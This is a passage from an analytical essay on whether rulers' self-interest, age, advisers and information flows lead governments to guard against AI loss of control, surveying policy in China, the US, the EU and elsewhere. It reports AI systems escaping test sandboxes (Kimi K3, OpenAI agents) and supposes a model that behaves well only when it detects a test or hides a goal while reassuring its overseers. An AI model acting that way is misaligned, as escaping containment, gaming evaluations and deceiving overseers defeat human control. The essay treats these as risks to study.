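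Plenty of people in their seventies would like to live longer and would still refuse to risk everyone's life for it. Putin's long quarantine during the Covid-19 epidemic is better evidence of how much he values his own life. But he was avoiding a risk then, which doesn't show whether he would take one to live longer. It would be much more worrying if a ruler overrode his engineers' warnings about a dangerous AI because he wanted the medicine it might discover.

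### Whether older leaders take more risks

If old leaders have less to lose, they might also start more wars. Horowitz and Stam (2005), in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002 and found that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate military disputes. But in regimes dominated by one man, the relative risk of conflict fell as the leader aged.

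A country's circumstances can affect both the age of its leader and its chance of war. For example, voters who expect trouble abroad may prefer an older candidate. *Leader age and international conflict* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2023) addresses this problem by studying very close elections between candidates of very different ages, where luck largely determined the winner. Countries in which the older candidate narrowly won were much less likely to engage in military conflict. This is better evidence that age itself makes leaders more cautious, but it comes only from democracies, and the same test can't be run on dictators because they don't win office in close elections.

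The evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that old dictators are reckless, at least in foreign policy. But winning a war won't make an old ruler young again, so he has no reason to hurry it along before he dies. He could be cautious about war and still want to gamble on AI because it might save his life.

There is more support for the idea that rulers neglect the future when they expect to be gone soon. *No Country for Old Men* (Jong-A-Pin and Mierau, 2011) models a dictator who has to spread his country's resources over his reign. He uses them up sooner when his risk of death or overthrow is higher, and the economy grows more slowly. Data on dictators from 116 countries fit the prediction. The analysis controls for lasting differences between dictators, so the result doesn't simply come from badly run countries having older rulers.

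In *To Invest or Insure?*, Wright (2008) makes a similar argument about foreign aid. A dictator who expects to stay long has more reason to invest aid in public goods. One who expects to fall soon starts to behave like Olson's roving bandit. He spends the aid on repression and on buying off opponents, or saves it for himself in case he loses power. Using data from 71 developing countries between 1961 and 2001, Wright finds that aid works better under dictators with longer time horizons.

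Both studies measure economic results, not spending to prevent disasters. But safety research that takes 20 years to produce benefits is also a long-term investment, so an ageing dictator may well neglect it for the same reason.

### Children, parties and a place in history

A ruler who loves his children has a reason to care about a catastrophe that he will not live to see. Suppose he values his son's life half as much as his own, and the son has a 0.5 percent chance of dying each year. The son then has a 90 percent chance of being alive in 20 years, and concern for him adds about $45 billion to the ruler's stake, for a total of $81 billion. The ruler spends $2.1 billion on preventing the distant catastrophe, which leaves a risk of 1.2 percent, almost as low as if the danger were immediate.

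Concern for his son does less to deter him from gambling on a longer life. It lowers the highest risk he would accept to avoid a five-year delay from 23 percent to 16 percent. Even if he valued his son's life as much as his own, he would accept nearly 13 percent, because a successful launch would save them both from old age.

Some rulers also hope to hand power to their children. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2007) uses data on 258 autocrats who were not monarchs and looks closely at 22 cases in which a son might have taken over. In seven of these cases, the ruler had come to power before his party existed. Five of those rulers groomed a son, and all five sons took office. In the other 15 cases, the party existed before the ruler came to power, and only three sons took office. The next leader usually came from the party instead.

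Choosing an heir can endanger a ruler. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that most dictators avoid naming a successor because that person could gather supporters and remove the dictator early. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, handed the presidency to a chosen successor in 2019 and kept much of his power behind the scenes. In January 2022 his successor used protests to push him aside, and Nazarbayev's family lost much of its wealth and status. A ruler who has seen this happen may prefer to have no political heir, although he can still love his children.

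A ruling party can outlive any of its leaders. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87 percent of cases, the regime was still in place a year later, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). In Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), a researcher puts the figure at about 80 percent even where one man dominated the government. A general of 50 can therefore hope to keep his position after the ruler's death, and he has good reason to worry about a catastrophe 20 years away. If the ruler needs his support, that concern should have some effect on policy.

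But the party has to be strong enough to make an old leader listen. Rulers who have spent decades getting rid of rivals, as Putin has, leave few people who could do this, so their own short time horizons matter most.

A ruler may also want people to admire him after he is dead. Extinction would leave nobody to do so, whether it came in five years or 50, so this reason to prevent it doesn't weaken as he ages. Yet the wish for a place in history could make him hurry. Bostrom mentions glory and influence as reasons some people might want to speed up superintelligence. An old ruler who wants the credit for it has to launch it before his successor can.

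## What rulers are told about AI risk and what they have done

Self-interest can make a ruler careful about AI only if he thinks the danger is real, sees that his own country's AI adds to it, and knows what would reduce it. He learns much of this from people whose careers depend on pleasing him.

### What a false belief costs

In the earlier model of safety spending, the ruler knew the risk. Suppose the true risk is still 10 percent and he still has $100 billion at stake, but his advisers give him a lower figure. He then spends what the lower risk would justify.

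| Risk he believes in | Spending on safety | Risk he thinks is left | True risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.3 billion | 1% | 1% |
| 5% | $1.6 billion | 1% | 2% |
| 2% | $0.7 billion | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | Nothing | 1% | 10% |

An adviser who understates the danger tenfold therefore does as much damage as a shelter that saves nine tenths of the ruler's stake.

A ruler can also accept the 10 percent figure but blame most of the risk on other countries. If he attributes nine tenths of it to foreign AI, he has only 1 percentage point to prevent at home, which in this model is too little to justify spending his first dollar on it. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the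 risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). He may be right, but a leader who heard only such warnings would have no reason to restrain Chinese companies. A month before Chen wrote this, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the closed environment where Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it.

A ruler may also buy the wrong protection. If his officials spend $2.3 billion training chatbots not to discuss politics and call it AI safety, he will think he has cut the risk to 1 percent when it is still 10 percent.

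### Loyal advisers and competent ones

The economists Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, explain why a dictator may choose bad advisers on purpose. He needs someone who can tell a real threat from a false alarm. A competent adviser does this better, but he can also tell when the ruler is vulnerable, and therefore when it would be in his own interest to change sides. So an insecure ruler may prefer a loyal but incompetent adviser, even when he could appoint anyone.

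Suppose, for illustration, that a competent adviser notices a plot 90 percent of the time but joins it 40 percent of the time, while a loyalist notices it only 60 percent of the time but joins it 5 percent of the time. The ruler survives if his adviser both notices the plot and stays loyal. His chances are 54 percent with the competent adviser (0.9 × 0.6) and 57 percent with the loyalist (0.6 × 0.95), so he chooses the loyalist.

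An adviser would have much less to gain by siding with an AI that might kill him too. If neither the competent adviser nor the loyalist would defect to it, the competent one would miss an AI danger 10 percent of the time and the loyalist 40 percent. A ruler who chooses the loyalist therefore gains three percentage points of safety from plotters but becomes four times as likely to overlook the AI danger.

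A ruler could give the two jobs to different people. A scientist who commands no troops is a small threat, so he can risk employing a brilliant one. Stalin did this when he had physicists he did not fully trust build the atomic bomb, supervised by his secret police chief. But the scientists who check a very powerful AI also have access to it, and that access might be more useful to a plotter than an army division.

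There is evidence that dictators make this trade. Egorov and Sonin cite a study of China's Cultural Revolution, in which Mao Zedong purged the most competent members of the elite and replaced them with mediocre ones. Another study, of 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army, found that when the regime worries more about enemies at home than abroad, it favours politically loyal officers over those with combat experience.

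They also use the records of Hitler, Stalin and Mao against Olson's argument that a ruler with a large stake in his country will look after it. All three had enormous power, which by Olson's reasoning gave them enormous stakes, yet they caused some of the worst disasters in history. This objection is weaker against the argument about AI, which concerns a catastrophe that would kill the ruler too. Stalin and Mao could survive the famines they caused, and both died of natural causes in office.

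Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist ruler of Romania, is a more troubling example. In December 1989 he called a mass rally in Bucharest to show popular support. The crowd turned on him, and a firing squad shot him four days later. He had strong reason to want the truth about his own safety, and a large secret police force to gather it.

### Bad news on its way up

Even competent people may keep quiet if the ruler punishes those who bring bad news. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain as if the reports were true, and tens of millions of people starved.

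People working on an AI project have similar reasons to keep quiet. Suppose an engineer notices that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. His manager has promised the ministry a launch date, and the minister has promised the ruler that the country will overtake its rival. If a warning has to pass through four people, and each has a 70 percent chance of passing it on, it reaches the ruler only 24 percent of the time. A second, independent chain of four would raise this to 42 percent. Rulers who set up rival security agencies were adding chains of this kind to get news of coups.

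A free press would also keep a dictator informed, and cheaply, but his subjects read it too. They may learn that he is corrupt or incompetent and, worse for him, how many other people think so. Egorov and Sonin call this the dictator's informational dilemma. He can rely on secret services instead, but then he has to share power and money with them. In their account, dictatorships with more oil have less media freedom because a ruler with oil can stay in power while poorly informed, whereas one without it needs to know whether his officials are doing their jobs.

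Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could make it even harder for dictators to learn what frightened officials won't tell them, though rulers might hope it would help. AI systems learn from data, and in a dictatorship the data are already wrong because people censor themselves. If a system labels one district dangerous, the police make more arrests there, and the arrests seem to confirm the label. The ruler becomes more confident without becoming better informed. The problem would be even worse if he asked an AI whether it was safe, since a system hiding a goal would have reason to reassure him.

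Much of the warning about AI is public, though, unlike the plans for a coup. Foreign scientists have written about loss of control for years, and Musk says he warned Chinese leaders in person in 2023. The Straits Times reports that warnings from Anthropic researchers, who fear that AI could escape human control and even cause human extinction, drew attention in China. So leaders of the major powers have very probably heard the argument.

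Chinese leaders may not believe the warnings, which come largely from people in a rival country that would benefit if China slowed down. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Anthropic's proposal to slow AI development a Cold War tactic. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

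Dictators can pay a great deal for information when they fear someone. The researcher Adrian Zenz estimated that China spent 1.24 trillion yuan on domestic security in 2017, almost a fifth more than it spent on defence. Most of this would have gone on ordinary policing, courts and prisons. But 1 percent of the total is nearly $2 billion, close to what the ruler with $100 billion at stake would spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. A large state can afford to look for this danger if its ruler sees it as a threat to himself.

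### What three explanations predict

We have to infer a ruler's motives by comparing what his government has done with what each motive would lead it to do. If he wants to protect his own life, he should accept limits that hold back his own country's AI developers. If he neglects the danger, as selectorate theory predicts for public goods in general, he should do little beyond making statements. If he cares mainly about political control, he should regulate AI that threatens his rule and do little about the risk that humans lose control of AI.

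| What the government does | Self-preservation | Neglect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes speeches about keeping AI under human control | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Enforces rules on what AI may say about politics | No clear prediction | Unlikely | Likely |
| Makes developers able to stop their AI | Likely | Unlikely | Possible, to keep AI obedient |
| Limits how capable its own country's AI may become | Likely if rivals do the same | Very unlikely | Unlikely |

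Actions that are easy for any ruler to take are weak evidence of motive. Suppose that a ruler who fears for his life has a 90 percent chance of making a speech about human control, a neglectful ruler 70 percent, and one who wants control 80 percent. An observer who thought the three motives equally likely would raise the probability that the ruler fears for his life only from 33 to 38 percent after hearing the speech.

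Suppose the same rulers have a 30, 1 and 2 percent chance of imposing a costly limit on their own AI. News of such a limit would raise the probability of self-preservation from 33 to 91 percent. If a government imposed none, the probability would fall only to 26 percent, because even a frightened ruler may be waiting for his rival to stop too. These numbers are guesses, but the imbalance between them explains why the question can remain open after years of speeches.

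### What Chinese leaders have said about loss of control

China is the most important case because it is the only dictatorship whose companies build AI close to the frontier. It is an imperfect example of one-man rule. Egorov and Sonin count the Communist Party among the few authoritarian parties that changed leaders regularly, as it did between 1976 and 2019. They cite one study that found its system of job rotation and promotion kept it from choosing loyalty over competence, and another that found favouritism in promotions to the highest posts. Xi has since freed himself from most of the party's limits on its leader, but a cautious AI policy could reflect the fears of younger officials, who have longer to live than he does.

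In April 2025, Xi spoke about AI to the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so most senior officials. He said it brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). DigiChina's *Forum* notes that this was the Politburo's second study session on AI, after one in 2018. The newsletter ChinaTalk judged his remarks on safety more forward-looking than those of 2018, and possibly more so than any he had personally made before.

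At the same session he stressed the importance of China achieving superiority in AI and called for better Chinese chips and software, according to a Georgetown University translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The speech required no sacrifice from the government, and all three explanations fit it. It is mainly useful as evidence that he is unlikely to be ignorant of the risks.

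The government's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, already included AI security among the risks it covered. Such planning requires few resources and helps with fraud or a failed computer network as much as with an AI takeover, so it is only slight evidence that rulers are protecting themselves rather than neglecting the risk.

China's regulators have described loss of control more explicitly in successive safety frameworks, according to the Straits Times. In September 2024, the first framework said nobody could rule out future AI obtaining resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. A year later, Framework 2.0 added that this might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's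 website explained that the principle was about threats to human survival.

The third version came out in September 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, says that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and calls for vigilance about whether it will develop faster than people can foresee or control. The committee also names promoting AI innovation as the first priority.

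These frameworks are guidance and require little of the government, as one would expect if rulers were neglecting the risk. But they include a scenario in which AI copies itself and competes with the human race. A censor would have no use for that scenario, so its inclusion is evidence against the idea that Chinese officials care only about political control.

In May 2026 China's internet regulator and other agencies came closer to a real demand when they issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own instead of just answering questions. The agencies told developers to improve their ability to detect improper behaviour by an agent, intervene, block it and recover from it. They listed "operational loss of control" among the risks, and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Complying takes some engineering work, but it adds less of a burden than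 it might seem to, because customers also want agents they can stop.

The agent guidelines are modest evidence that rulers act to protect themselves from AI. The guidelines also suit a ruler who wants his machines to obey him, regardless of what the machines do to everyone else.

The Straits Times adds that Chinese standards let developers hire outsiders to assess their models. But China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside its AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated. In August 2026 a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law. A law that made companies prove they could control a model before releasing it would be much stronger evidence than the frameworks.

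### Chinese rules that carry penalties

China's most demanding rules for AI companies govern what chatbots say. Rules published in 2023 forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state, and require many services to pass a security assessment. A 2024 technical document from TC260 sets out how to test a chatbot. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 percent of the sampled questions it is supposed to refuse.

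These tests take time and cost companies money, and the government accepts that some products will reach the market later. They fit the control explanation best. They also show that China can make its developers wait when its leaders take a danger seriously, so if its leaders don't do the same about loss of control, it isn't because they lack power over developers.

Later enforcement mostly concerned honesty and quality. In 2026 the regulator penalised apps including Jianying, a video editor, and Jimeng AI, an image and video generator, for breaking rules on labelling AI-made content (Mills 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). Labels protect ordinary people from fraud, but they also help officials trace a fake video of a politician. In July a state-led project began building a safety benchmark, or standard test, for AI models. It addresses problems such as data leaks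 and false statements that a model presents as fact (Chen 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). Neither measure does much to stop an AI takeover, but both are slight evidence against pure neglect, because they protect the public at some expense to companies.

China's attitude to open-weight models is harder to reconcile with self-preservation. The developer of such a model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can run it, change it and remove its safeguards. If the model later turned out to be dangerous, nobody could take it back. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how Beijing is using this kind of AI to win over other countries. China would lose customers and influence if it banned open-weight models, so whether its leaders do so is a good test of how worried they are. They have not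 banned them, although Framework 3.0 now extends its guidance to open-source models.

They may still be acting sensibly given their beliefs. Open models have defensive uses. The AI company Hugging Face used one from China to investigate a break-in by OpenAI agents that had escaped in July 2026, because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful. If Chinese officials think today's models can't cause a catastrophe, they can release them now and plan to stop later, but that plan requires them to recognise a dangerous model before they release it.

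### Russia and the Gulf monarchies

Vladimir Putin told Russian students in September 2017 that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. Later that month he visited Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and asked its head, Arkady Volozh, when AI would "eat us". Volozh said he hoped it never would. He pointed out that excavators dig better than people with shovels but don't eat anyone, and Putin replied that excavators don't think.

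His question was better than the answer he got. The exchange shows that a dictator can think of the danger on his own, and that an expert may prefer to reassure him. It didn't require the government to do anything, and it doesn't show whether he would neglect the danger or act to save himself. Russia also has little frontier AI of its own, so it could impose strict limits on its developers without giving up much or making the world much safer.

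Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates went further in their public statements. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with China, the United States and more than 20 other countries. The signatories accepted that the most capable AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that people might have trouble controlling it, but the declaration was not binding.

In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. The Emirati rulers were ready to spend heavily on more AI, whereas signing the declaration had cost them nothing. This is evidence for neglect over self-preservation, though they would host other countries' models and could do little by themselves to make those models safe. Oil money also lets Gulf rulers do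 without a free press, which might tell them things about the project that their officials are reluctant to report.

### The United States and Europe

If dictators neglect AI risk because they need so few supporters, elected governments should do noticeably better. The United States government's record doesn't fit this prediction well.

In September 2026 Donald Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main safeguard (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). At a summit in November he opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and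 incident channel*).

Trump needs tens of millions of supporters and could himself die in an AI catastrophe, so he has both motives that should make a leader careful. He says he is avoiding new guardrails to keep America's lead. A leader who neglected the risk might do this, but so would one who feared his rival's AI more than his own.

The American government has accepted one real cost, which is lost sales for American companies. In November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The restrictions might reduce the risk of a catastrophe if they slow a dangerous Chinese project. But fear of China as a rival explains them better than fear of losing control of AI, because they place no limit on American developers. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American developers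 needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

California has done more than the federal government. Since January 2026, its law SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, including a loss of control that injures or kills someone. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is small for a company that spends billions of dollars on computers. Still, the law binds local companies and explicitly covers loss of control, and the politicians who passed it answer to a very large electorate.

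The European Union has the strongest law of the governments compared here. Its AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose the greatest risks to assess and reduce those risks. Companies can show they are complying by following a code of practice, which lists loss of control as one of the risks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

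Regulating frontier AI is politically easier for European governments than it looks, because most of the companies that build frontier models are American and the rules hurt few employers at home. The EU was less firm about rules that affected a wide range of European businesses. In July 2026 it postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The law fits selectorate theory's claim that leaders with large coalitions protect the public more. But it is weak evidence about whether European leaders fear for their own lives, since it came out of years of bargaining about consumer safety and basic rights.

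France tried to persuade other governments to join its efforts. On November 9, 2026, France and five other countries, including Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to have AI tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. But the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Because the signatories gave up almost nothing, their promise is about as consistent with rulers neglecting the risk as with rulers trying to protect themselves.

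Neither China nor the United States signed, so the call lacked the support of the two governments with the most power to stop a frontier project. Their refusal can't show that one kind of regime cares less than the other, since both refused.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Those two governments prefer to deal with each other directly. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The arrangement for further talks lapsed after the change of president in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

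Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI again when Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). This time trade negotiators took charge. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this was because they already met often and had a stable channel, and they would probably concentrate on export controls and the governance of AI models. The two sides held the first session in September, during their eighth round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the Chinese account). Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security, but he kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

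By then, concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for Xi's visit to the White House later that month, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's State Council still called it AI in its English version of the agreement, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both versions.

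The channel is a sensible, cheap precaution that could stop a government from mistaking a runaway AI for a deliberate attack. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. Public statements also don't specify who would answer a call or what would happen next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

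A leader can only report what he knows, so the channel is limited by how much bad news reaches him at home. In the earlier example, an engineer's warning had a 24 percent chance of reaching the ruler. If the ruler then withheld half of the incidents he learned about because they would embarrass him, his rival would hear of about one in eight. An American president might learn of more accidents if companies disclosed them publicly, but he too depends on companies to notice and admit them.

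Neither country gave up any AI development in September. Two rulers who feared a catastrophe might well begin with an agreement this small, because each would need confidence in the other before stopping development. But they might also agree to this much, and nothing more, if they wanted to look responsible. The agreement is therefore only slight evidence that they acted out of self-preservation.

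*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent offered more detail on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Sharing test methods would be the most useful part for a ruler worried about his own AI, since it could correct what his officials tell him. It resembles Hinton's proposal for shared safety research. It also requires little of either leader, so the offer is weak evidence of how much either would sacrifice.

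Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's report (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that a human should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. Xinhua's report doesn't mention that agreement.

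If both armies kept the promise, they would give up some speed in battle. A rival would find it hard to check whether a human had made a decision or merely approved what a machine recommended, and the word "major" leaves room for autonomous weapons in smaller operations. The promise is the clearest case so far of both leaders endorsing a restriction on their own use of AI. A ruler could also want it for entirely selfish reasons, since it keeps the power to start a war in his own hands.
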